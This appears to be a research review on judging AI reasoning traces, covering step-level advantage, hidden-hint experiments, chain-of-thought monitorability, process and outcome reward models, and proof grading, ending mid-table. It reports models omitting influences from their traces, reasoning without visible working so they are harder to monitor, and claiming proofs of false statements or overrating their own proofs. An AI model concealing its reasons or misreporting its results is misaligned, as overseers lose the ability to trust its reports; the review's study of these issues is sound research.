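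Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they could be at least 95% confident that it changed the share by more than 0.1. In their main test, on math solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking off, only 1.8% of steps qualified.

Du and colleagues then asked other models to predict each step's advantage from the text. Their main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks the consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02. They estimate that a perfect model would score roughly 0.5 to 0.6 rather than 1, because 50 reruns give only an estimate of a step's true effect.

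The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about a ninth of the ceiling. Models trained for the task scored between 0.28 and 0.30 on traces with wrong final answers, but only between 0.065 and 0.10 on traces with correct ones. Even the higher scores may overstate the models' ability, because the consequential step in a trace with a wrong answer is often the line that states the answer, and a judge can learn to pick that line without following the argument.

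When the trained models selected the 0.5% of steps they considered most important in correct traces, only 8% to 16% of those steps were consequential. A judge trying to reward the insight that solved a problem would therefore usually reward an inconsequential step instead.

A step can have no advantage and still be necessary, so this doesn't show that the judges misunderstood the mathematics. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long multiplication that a model always gets right but can't skip. Rerunning the model from just before the multiplication produces the same multiplication again, so the step's advantage is zero. A judge who correctly called the step essential to the argument would still be wrong by the measure that Du and colleagues used.

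The same ambiguity affects one of Du and colleagues' broader conclusions. With thinking on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's traces that were likely, from the first step onward, to reach a correct answer rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts writing. It could also mean that the model needs to write out the steps and has become reliable at doing so.

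Bachmann and colleagues used a similar method, rerunning the model 128 times at each point and measuring how often it reached the correct answer. They found that models don't always struggle where a reader would expect. On one problem, getting through what looked like the hardest part barely improved Qwen2.5-1.5B's chances of reaching the correct answer. The main obstacle was a seemingly easier part, where it had to work out one quantity from another and add the two.

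They also found correct traces in which the chance of success stayed near zero until the end, which they associate with lucky guesses. On AIME 2024 problems that the model did not always solve, this pattern appeared in 20% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces and none of Qwen3-32B's. In such cases, a judge can learn almost nothing from the working about how the model reached the answer.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

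Researchers can also plant an influence in the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints that pointed to a particular answer and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in the trace. A judge therefore can't assume that the trace includes all of the model's reasons.

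Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test with three small models. When the hint changed a model's answer, the trace failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They argue that this makes the trace incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because a trace condenses a very large computation into a few sentences and will leave things out even if everything in it is accurate.

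Their strongest evidence comes from mixing prompts and traces. They compared the probability of the hinted answer in three situations:

- direct effect = probability with the hinted prompt and the original trace − probability with the original prompt and the original trace
- indirect effect = probability with the original prompt and the trace written under the hint − probability with the original prompt and the original trace

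Suppose a model gives option B a 10% chance without a hint. Adding a hint for B while keeping the original trace raises this to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but inserting the trace the model wrote with it gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. The trace would then carry part of the hint's influence even though it never mentions the hint.

For hints attributed to a Stanford professor, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three models on all three datasets, so the traces did influence the answers. But in a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, traces written under hints hidden in the prompt's metadata made the hinted answer less likely, so they can't explain why the model switched to it.

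A positive indirect effect is only partly reassuring for a judge. The trace contains an argument for B that moved the model towards B, but it doesn't show that the model might never have made that argument without the professor's opinion. A judge who used the trace to predict how the model would answer the same question without the hint could easily be wrong, whether one calls the trace unfaithful or incomplete.

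Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% with 16 traces. They take the rise as a sign that models omit the hint for lack of room. That argument is weak, because the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces whatever the reason for the omissions. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 89%. For hints in metadata or formatting, sampling more traces barely raised this chance for the small models.

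Their measurements of mentions are also unreliable. They used a language model to detect mentions, and when they checked its output by hand, only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it had found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's wording and got the same overall result, so the problem doesn't undermine all of their findings.

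Du and colleagues ran their own hint experiment, in which Qwen3-1.7B judged whether the writer of an anecdote had behaved badly. When the prompt included a cue suggesting that the writer had not, the share of answers agreeing with this view rose from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. The cue had apparently settled most answers before the model wrote anything. These results are also compatible with an indirect effect, since a model could write the same biased argument, and depend on it, every time.

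The contents of a trace can still be valuable evidence about a model's intentions. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's chain of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Finding a plan to cheat in the trace is a good reason to suspect the model, but not finding one is a much weaker reason to trust it.

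### Work that never gets written

Models can also leave steps out because they no longer need to write them down. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening, including the need for visible reasoning on hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. For earlier models, the limit was at most about 6 minutes. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, found that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts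 of text.

A gap in a trace is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose the entire trace for the train journey is "13:15 minus 9:40 is 215 minutes." A judge who grades coherence might mark it down because it leaves out the 240 and the 25. But a model that can do this subtraction without writing it out may be at least as reliable as one that needs three lines. A judge who compares the two models by the completeness of their traces could rank the weaker one higher.

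Assuming that the model did the missing work would be just as risky, because a model that guessed could have written the same line. The judge can do the subtraction to check whether 215 is correct, but that doesn't show how the model got it. Asking the model a few similar questions with different times would tell the judge more, because a model is unlikely to guess correctly every time.

When the judge can't redo the missing step, it is usually fairest to treat the step as unknown, neither an error nor a success, and to give more weight to any evidence about the answer. Proofs are an exception. If the user asked for a complete argument, a missing step in the final text is a defect in the response, even if the model worked it out correctly without writing it down.

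## Which ways of scoring a trace work best?

The best-supported method so far is to train a judge that reads the whole trace, writes out its own check and gives one verdict on the answer. Scoring each step separately works well on short math solutions, but in a long trace a single low score can give a correct answer a low overall score. Comparing the content of several traces has helped a little. Scores based only on how a trace is organized have not yet shown a clear advantage over comparing final answers. "Quality" in this section means a correct answer, except where a judge had to find flawed steps or match another judge's preferences.

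### What reward models read

An outcome reward model takes a question and a complete solution and returns a number between 0 and 1. To train one, researchers sample many solutions and label each 1 if its final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −log(score) if the label is 1, and −log(1 − score) if the label is 0

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the answer is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong, so training pushes the score towards the probability that the answer is correct.

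A process reward model applies the same loss to each step. Its input is the question and the solution up to that step, and the label marks whether the step is correct. The labels can come from people, from a stronger model, or from a program that reruns the model that wrote the solution from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Training normally leaves out the steps after the first wrong one, because by convention they all count as wrong too. The system combines the step scores into one score for the solution, usually by taking the minimum, the product or the last score.

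Outcome reward models read the entire solution and can use anything in it to predict their label, which concerns the final answer. "Process versus outcome" is therefore a different distinction from "trace versus answer", though the two are easy to confuse. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that outcome models read the entire solution, but even its abstract describes them as assessing only the final answer. The table shows the four types of reward model that Lee and colleagues compared, along with majority vote.

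| Method | What it reads | Training labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | Question and whole solution | One per solution | One number |
| Process model | Question and solution, up to each step in turn | One per step | Step scores combined |
| Generative outcome model | Question and whole solution | One per solution, plus written checks that reached the right verdict | Average probability of "Yes" after several written checks |
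| Generative process model | Question and solution, stopping at the first step it rejects | One per step, plus written checks that got those steps right | Average probability of "Yes" after several written checks |
| Majority vote | Final answers only | None | Number of matching answers |

Lee and colleagues tested whether outcome models use the steps in a solution. They took solutions with correct answers, kept the last step, and replaced the earlier steps with ones from other solutions. The outcome models accepted far fewer of the altered solutions, and the effect was stronger in larger models. A model that had only memorized which answer goes with which question would have accepted almost as many as before.

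Process and outcome models both take the trace as input, so comparing them can't show whether using the trace helps. For best-of-N selection, the natural answer-only baseline is majority vote, also called self-consistency, which samples N solutions and keeps the most common answer. It needs no judge, but it works only when answers are short enough to match, so it can't choose between essays.

### Early results in math

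In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared step labels with final-answer labels on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Both led to similar rates of wrong final answers. Their best results lowered that rate from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Reaching that low a share required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them.

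*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) gave process models much of their reputation. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition math problems. They then used reward models to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The chosen answer was correct for 78.2% of the problems with the process model, 72.4% with the outcome model, and 69.6% with majority vote.

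The process reward model beat majority vote by 8.6 points, and the outcome reward model beat it by 2.8. These margins are a better measure of the value of reading the working than the gap between the two models, which has attracted the most attention. The two models also had different training sets, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap between them. The solutions were short and orderly, which suits a judge that works step by step.

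### When a corrected error sinks the trace

Suppose a system has two attempts at the train problem and must keep one. The first attempt makes a mistake and fixes it, and a process model gives its five steps these invented scores:

- "9:40 to 13:40 is 4 hours, so 240 minutes." (0.97)
- "The train gets in 25 minutes before that. 240 − 25 = 225." (0.08)
- "That looks off." (0.80)
- "240 − 25 = 215." (0.95)
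- "Counting up: 20 + 180 + 15 = 215." (0.96)

The second attempt begins with the same step (0.97). It then says that the train gets in 35 minutes before 13:40, which is wrong, but the model lowers the score only to 0.35. Its last step, 240 − 35 = 205, is correct arithmetic (0.90).

| Way of combining | First attempt (215) | Second attempt (205) | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.08 | 0.35 | 205 |
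| Product | 0.06 | 0.31 | 205 |
| Last step | 0.96 | 0.90 | 215 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.74 | 215 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, using the minimum step score rejects both attempts. If we have to keep one, we keep the wrong answer, because the worst step in that attempt scores higher than the 0.08 given to the worst step in the correct one. The 0.08 is a fair score for that step, and someone grading the soundness of every line might want it to count. But it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, and *ReasoningFlow* found that most errors in long traces never affect the final answer.

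Using the last step's score or the mean score instead may not solve the problem. Process models are usually trained without labelled steps after an error, so they don't learn to score a recovery highly. Lee and colleagues tried all four rules and found only marginal differences, with the minimum slightly ahead.

They also looked at solutions in ProcessBench, where people marked the errors. Of these, 15.3% had at least one wrong step but a correct answer. Process models did especially badly on this group, and larger ones did worse than smaller ones, whereas outcome models improved with size. Since every answer in the group is correct, the test measures only false rejections. Some of these solutions may also reach the correct answer because their errors cancel out, rather than because the errors were corrected.

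### Four reward models across 14 subjects

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the advantage of process models holds outside math, using questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. They trained the four types of reward model from the same starting models. Llama-3.1-70B labelled the steps because expert labels would have been expensive in fields such as law and medicine. The solutions were much shorter than a modern reasoning trace because the five models that wrote them mostly put their working straight into the reply.

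In math, process models beat outcome models, as in the earlier work, and the generative models beat both. The smallest outcome model did worse than majority vote. Across the 14 subjects, however, the generative outcome model came first, the plain outcome and process models were about equal, and the generative process model came last. The ranking was the same when the reward models started from Qwen3-8B.

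Unlike the plain outcome model, the generative one wrote out its own check before giving a verdict and averaged ten such checks, but it had no more of the trace to read. This took over a hundred times as long per solution (0.0571 seconds against 0.0005). The result fits the earlier finding that judges improve when they can reason before they decide. But the study included no generative judge trained on only the question and the final answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the trace and how much from the judge's own work.

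One proposed reason for the weakness of process models is that their errors accumulate as traces get longer. If a step scorer wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts every step of a flawless solution 82% of the time with 10 steps but only 13% of the time with 100. Lee and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the error of a process model's combined score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error has a fixed limit. That limit depends on an assumption about how variable the outcome model's errors are, so the proof doesn't show that a judge can assess 300 steps as well as 30.

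Their data support the length explanation best for the generative process model, whose gain over majority vote tended to be smaller in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.608). The correlation was near zero for the plain process model, at −0.058. It was 0.316 and 0.399 for the two outcome models, but with only 14 subjects, correlations of that size could easily be chance. "Long" is also relative, since the longest group in another of their tests began at 14 steps.

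The other proposed reason is label noise, meaning wrong step labels from the model that did the labelling. The abstract gives this as the reason for the generative process model's poor results, but the experiments suggest a more complicated explanation. When Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped step labels in the math data, the plain process model got much worse, while the generative one was not affected much.

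They trace the generative process model's trouble to how they built its training set. They kept a written check only if it agreed with the step labels up to the first error. Long solutions offer more chances to disagree, so the filter removed many of them, leaving 94,156 checks compared with 171,780 for the generative outcome model. In subjects where this changed the mix of lengths most, the generative process model gained least over majority vote. The explanation is reasonable, but their attempt to confirm it failed. Better labels and a looser filter kept more checks, but the mix of lengths stayed much the same and the results didn't improve.

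### Scoring long, untidy traces

The thinking text of a reasoning model has more branches and dead ends than the solutions in these experiments. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that older process models struggle with it because they were trained on tidy final responses. They used one of the strongest, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, to score the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini thinking model on 1,000 problems. Its scores for the two models overlapped heavily on their thinking text and separated more clearly on their final responses. This is only indirect evidence that the scorer had trouble with thinking text, because the comparison tested whether its scores separated the two models, not whether they separated right answers from wrong ones.

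Their own model scores both parts of the output. In training, each step of the thinking gets a target built from three measures:

- how similar the step is to the matching step of the final response;
- how sound GPT-4o judges the step to be;
- how well the step follows from the one before, compared with steps from unrelated traces.

A fourth target covers the whole trace. GPT-4o extracts the general strategy, another model tries to solve the problem several times by following it, and the target is the share of those attempts that succeed. When ReasonFlux-PRM scores a new output, it averages its step scores and adds a weighted score for the whole:

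score = mean of the step scores + α × whole-trace score

A corrected mistake therefore lowers the score a little instead of determining it. The similarity measure rewards a step for matching the final response even when that response is wrong, so a trace that argues consistently for a wrong answer would score well.

Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 6.3% from best-of-N selection with the 7-billion-parameter version of ReasonFlux-PRM. As N grew, it pulled ahead of older process models, including one about ten times its size, on two AIME exams, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. They also plot majority vote but don't report the size of the gap between it and ReasonFlux-PRM. The model that wrote the solutions came from their training experiments and had apparently been trained on traces that ReasonFlux-PRM picked, which may have given their scorer an advantage. The AIME sets have only 30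 and 15 problems, so a single problem changes the score by several percentage points.

The experiment shows that a scorer trained on thinking text can beat scorers that weren't, but it doesn't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of averaging the steps.

### How well judges find the bad step

Step scores are only useful if the judge can tell which steps are bad. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested this with 450 solutions in which people had marked every step correct. One step near the middle of each was replaced with a plausible rewrite that didn't follow from the steps before it. The property the paper calls "faithfulness" is validity in this report's terms.

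In the first task, the judge saw the earlier steps and had to say whether the next one followed. In the second, it read the whole solution and had to identify the bad step, if there was one. Each balanced accuracy figure below is calculated from the two rates beside it.

| Judge | One step: bad flagged | One step: good flagged | One step: balanced accuracy | Whole solution: altered flagged | Whole solution: clean flagged | Whole solution: balanced accuracy |
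|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 86% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 83% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 91% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 77% |

The judges were good at assessing a step when someone pointed it out to them. When given the whole solution, they still flagged about nine in ten of the altered ones, but they also flagged between 40% and 55% of the clean ones. They named the exact step in only 56% to 68% of the altered solutions, so even when they were right to flag a solution, they often picked the wrong step.

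Checking one step at a time wouldn't necessarily be better. If o4-mini wrongly flagged 10.4% of good steps, and these mistakes were independent, it would flag at least one step in 76% of clean solutions with 13 steps, the typical length. When it read each solution all at once, it wrongly flagged 40.4% of the clean ones. The mistakes probably aren't independent, since some solutions are harder to follow than others, but the comparison suggests why rejecting a trace for its worst step can go wrong so often.

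Real errors may be harder to find than these planted ones. Mittal and Arike left all the other steps unchanged, so the planted error usually conflicts with the steps both before and after it. When a model makes a real mistake, it tends to continue from it, so the later steps are consistent with the mistake.

They also deleted steps to see whether judges notice gaps. With 70% of the middle steps missing, the average completeness score was still about 3 out of 4. GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges, produced the reference scores for this test with access to the full solution. Some of the deleted steps may also have been unnecessary. Still, such a high average suggests that the judges were reacting to how smoothly the remaining text read.

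A system can also restart from the weakest step in a trace. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, restart from the least confident step, which they find without reading the text for errors. Their method uses the routing probabilities of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. When these probabilities are spread more thinly or vary more within a step, existing process models tend to give the step a lower score.

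On three small models and six benchmarks, this method beat majority vote in all 18 combinations. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, average accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 48.5% for majority vote. But the system writes new solutions as well as scoring old ones, so this result doesn't show that its scores would be better for choosing from a fixed set. Deng and colleagues also trained an ordinary process model to predict the routing scores from text alone. It beat two earlier scorers that used automatic labels by 1.4 to 1.7 points on average. This approach avoids costly step labels, but its labels ultimately measure the teacher model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

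### Comparing traces with each other

Majority vote can fail when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024) describe a model that was asked for the nationality of an actor in the film "Hostage for a Day". Four of five attempts answered "American", and one correctly answered "Canadian". The attempts also contradicted each other about who the actor was, which you can't detect by counting the final answers.

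Their benchmark, R2PE, contains about 38,300 questions, each with five attempts by one of several older models. The task is to predict whether the most common answer is wrong. The baseline counts matching answers and, for most questions, flags an answer that fewer than three attempts share. Their method adds a score for how well the texts agree. A small language model estimates whether each sentence in one attempt is supported or contradicted by the sentences in another. The least supported sentence sets the score for the pair, and the method averages over all pairs. The final score gives equal weight to the texts and the answers:

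final score = ½ × (answer agreement + text agreement)

Both parts of the score range from −1 to 1, and the method flags an answer when their sum is negative. Four of the five answers matched, which gives an answer agreement of 0.6, so the method flagged "American" only because text agreement was below −0.6.

This beats an answer-only baseline, raising F1 for catching wrong answers by 5.1 points on average. But F1 depends on the cut-off and can rise just because a method flags more answers. If three-quarters of the answers were wrong, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 86%. A related measure that covers every cut-off rose by about 3 points, which is probably a better guide to the improvement.

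On GPT-4's answers to HotpotQA, the combined score caught 68 wrong answers that the count had missed, but it also rejected 53 correct answers that the count had accepted. In 14 of those 53 cases, the attempts contradicted each other but still reached the right answer. In another seven, they reached it by different valid routes. In 18, the language model that compared the sentences made a mistake.

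Half of the combined score is the answer count, so the overall result doesn't show how well the texts work alone. Xu and colleagues tested the texts separately on two of the datasets. The texts beat the count for seven of the ten combinations of dataset and model, tied for two, and lost for one. The loss was on HotpotQA with GPT-4, the strongest model, where F1 was 60.6% for the texts and 64.0% for the count. The texts in this test still included the final answers. When Xu and colleagues removed the answers from the texts but kept the count in the score, GPT-4's gain on HotpotQA disappeared (63.4%), while about half of its gain on the other dataset remained.

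### Scores based on structure

A score can also ignore what a trace claims and look at how it argues. Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small classifier to label each sentence with one or more of eight roles, such as claim, evidence, qualifier (a hedge) or monitoring (a comment on the model's own progress). Their score combines two parts:

TRACE = 0.7 × sentence score + 0.3 × transition score

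The sentence score is higher when a sentence has a clear role in an argument, and lower when it hedges or only comments on progress. The transition score rises when, for example, a claim follows evidence, and falls when a hedge follows a comment on progress. "Let me check. It might be 225" would therefore lower a trace's score, even if the check found an error. "240 − 25 = 215" and "240 − 25 = 225" should get the same labels, so the score can't distinguish the correct calculation from the wrong one. The classifier that assigns the labels is also imperfect, with an average F1 of 0.67 against human labels.

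Kim and Yang report a correlation of 0.74 between TRACE and accuracy. They calculated it from averages, one for each combination of seven models and 39 benchmarks, so it doesn't show that TRACE predicts whether a particular answer is correct. Models may hedge less on easy benchmarks, which would produce a strong correlation for the same reason that counting self-checks can mislead a judge.

Their results for the AIME exams are similar. DeepSeek-R1 got 92% of the problems right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 32%, but the two models' average scores were almost the same, at 0.581 and 0.582. Among individual answers, correct ones scored higher on average than incorrect ones in every subject area, by 0.038 to 0.071, but this comparison also mixes easy and hard questions.

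In a test on open-ended tasks, the score, which is based on the structure of the reasoning, was used to predict which of two models' responses GPT-4.1 would prefer. It was right 64.4% of the time in math, 55.8% in coding and 50.0% in creative writing, compared with 58.6%, 53.0% and 53.5% for a simple measure of vocabulary variety. An alternative to answer checking would be most useful in creative writing, but there the score did no better than chance.

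TRACE correlated with benchmark accuracy much more strongly than length, vocabulary variety or a measure of text predictability did. Kim and Yang didn't compare it with agreement among samples, so it is unknown whether TRACE beats an answer-only baseline.

SoT-Judge does include that comparison. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, convert each sentence of a response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They summarize how these numbers vary over the response and train a small model to predict from the summary whether the answer is correct. The judge doesn't check individual steps. It also uses only the text the service returns, which for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 would be the visible response, not the raw trace.

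On GPT-5.4's answers, SoT-Judge agreed with the answer key 76.7% of the time, averaged over four groups of tasks, compared with 58.9% for agreement among samples. It had similar leads for Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen-Max. But its whole lead on GPT-5.4's answers comes from four datasets in which the key seems to mark most answers wrong, about two-thirds on one and more than 90% on the other three. On DROP, which tests reading comprehension, SoT-Judge scored 94% and agreement among samples scored 5%, which is about what rejecting every answer and accepting every answer would score if 95% of them were wrong.

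GPT-5.4's 95% failure rate on these questions is hard to believe. In their other experiments, Gong and colleagues grade these same four datasets by word overlap, which gives partial credit. Converting those scores to right or wrong may have marked many good answers wrong because of their wording. A trained judge can learn to predict these errors from the style of the text, but a count of matching answers cannot.

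On the other 12 datasets, agreement among samples averaged 81% for GPT-5.4 and SoT-Judge averaged 72%.

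## When does a right answer hide bad reasoning?

A right answer is most likely to hide bad reasoning when the question is hard for the model but the answer is easy to guess. In this section, "quality" means sound reasoning, so a right answer with faulty working counts as a failure that answer-only scoring can't detect. Proofs are the clearest case because the task is to write out the reasoning itself. The best models now write sound proofs for most olympiad problems, but AI graders still often disagree with human experts about individual proofs.

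### Lucky guesses

Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, describe a model that was asked whether a photograph of a rugby match was taken in 1945, 1953 or 1961. The model argued in its trace that the scene fitted the years after the Second World War, with rugby regaining popularity "during the 1940s and 1950s", but then chose 1961, the correct answer.

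Schumann and Riezler call a trace process-correct if its reasoning is fully correct and leads to the right answer. They call a right answer with a faulty trace a false positive. This differs from a false pass, where the answer is wrong.

Lucky guesses make up a larger share of a model's right answers when questions have fewer options. Suppose a model can work out 10 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses on the other 90. With five options per question, it guesses about 18 correctly, so about 18 of its 28 right answers are lucky. With three options, about 30 of its 40 right answers are lucky, and with ten options, about 9 of 19.

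In practice nobody knows which answers were guesses, so Schumann and Riezler estimate whether the model can solve each question at all. They sample many traces for the question, count the right answers, and calculate the probability that the model's true success rate is better than guessing:

solvability = probability that the true success rate > 1 ÷ number of options

The calculation starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If c of G traces give the right answer, the updated beliefs about the rate follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + G − c. Applying the formula to 32 traces gives these values:

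| Right answers (of 32) | Three options | Five options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 18% | 77% |
| 8 | 18% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 71% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Eight right answers out of 32 is 25%, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three options but well above the 10% expected with ten.

On AQuA, a set of five-option math questions, this estimate closely followed the share of questions for which at least one of the 32 traces was process-correct. It is still only an estimate about the question, and a model can beat guessing by ruling out implausible options without a sound argument for the one it picks.

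Schumann and Riezler then checked how often right answers had sound traces. GPT-4.1 judged the traces with the correct answer in front of it.

| Model | AQuA (five options) | MATH (four options) | GSM8K (six options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 47.0% | 45.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 63.3% | 90.2% |

These are small, older models, and current ones would surely do better. On the other hand, the test included only questions where at least 6 of the 32 traces gave the right answer, so it left out the questions where luck matters most. The differences between the columns may have little to do with the number of options, since GSM8K is also the easiest set.

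Every answer in this test was right, so a judge who saw only the answers could do no better than pick a trace at random. An outcome reward model, trained only to predict whether answers are right, did much better. For Llama 3 1B on AQuA, its top-ranked trace was sound 67.3% of the time, compared with 47.0% for a random pick. Replacing the label for right answers with the solvability estimate raised this to 70.0%. The best possible result was 79.5%, because some questions had no sound trace to pick. This is good evidence that something beyond the answer reveals whether the reasoning is sound. However, the reward model used the internal state, at the end of the trace, of the model that wrote it, and a judge who reads only the text doesn't have that information.

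Picking the longest trace was the worst method tested for both models on all three datasets. For Llama 3 1B on AQuA, the longest trace was sound only 26.0% of the time.

The results depend on GPT-4.1's strict standard for sound reasoning. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 97% of 200 solutions to GSM8K problems, and in all six disagreements it rejected a solution that people had accepted. In one of these problems, a hurdler who takes 40 seconds improves his speed by 10%. The solution cuts his time by 10% to 36 seconds, which matches the answer key. GPT-4.1 correctly rejected it because the new time is 40 ÷ 1.1, or about 36.4 seconds, so the answer key is wrong. GPT-4.1 also rejected a solution that called a sum an "average" before correctly halving it in the next line, an error many graders would forgive.

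Seeing the correct answer may also make a judge too lenient. In a different trace for the rugby photograph, the model dated the clothing to the 1950s and 1960s and concluded that the year was around 1961. GPT-4.1 approved the trace, although the clothing would fit 1953 just as well.

### Proof scores in 2025 and 2026

Guessing helps little when the task is to write a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shortly after the contest. At the time, leading models were matching top human competitors on AIME, which asks only for numerical answers. Each model tried every problem four times, and two experts graded each finished proof out of 7 without seeing the raw traces.

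The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1 that came out after the problems were public, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven of the 11 models scored 2.0 or less. Only one of the 168 solutions from those seven earned full marks. Yet the models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous proof.

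Some of the failures look like habits from tasks that reward a short answer. Models often generalized a pattern from small cases without proof, which can still produce the right number. The opposite error occurred when QwQ correctly derived that the solutions to one problem were all the even numbers but gave only "2" as its final answer.

These scores are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO. On the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, a DeepSeek system scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

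A model that scores well on true statements may still claim to have proved false ones. MathArena also took results from recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 4.5%. Newer models may do better. But if every statement in a test is true, a model that always claims a proof will get a perfect score from a judge who doesn't read the proofs.

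### Do answer scores predict proof scores?

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses *IMO-Bench*, a set of tests at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, to measure both final answers and reasoning. The tests include 400 problems with short answers and 60 that need full proofs. Half of the proof problems are basic and half are advanced. Human experts graded the proofs.

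| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

GPT-5's scores of 65.6% and 20.0% come from different problems, and the advanced proofs are harder, so the drop doesn't mean that two-thirds of its right answers had bad reasoning behind them. A direct measurement would grade both the answer and the working of each solution.

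Comparing models avoids most of this difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 and o3 scored almost the same on short answers, but o3 scored nearly twice as high on the basic proofs and five times as high on the advanced ones. Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on short answers but lost to it on both sets of proofs. The small differences in answer scores would have been little help to someone choosing a model to write proofs.

In 2026, the model with the higher final-answer score again did worse on proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.8% on MathArena's final-answer problems and GPT-5.4 scored 82.3%, but on the USAMO, which grades full proofs, Gemini scored 74.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. The USAMO has only six problems, so a small gap would mean little, but this one is more than 20 points.

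### Scoring a proof and the model's opinion of it

If answers are a poor guide to proofs, something has to grade the proofs, and human experts are slow and expensive. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model, the verifier, to do it without a reference solution. It lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
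- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier's reward was at first 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to grade whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that grade. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

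The model that writes the proofs also has to grade itself. Without special training, it tended to claim that its proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is 1 minus the gap between the model's own score and the verifier's, multiplied by a grade for the written assessment. If that grade is always 1, the possible rewards include:

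| Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
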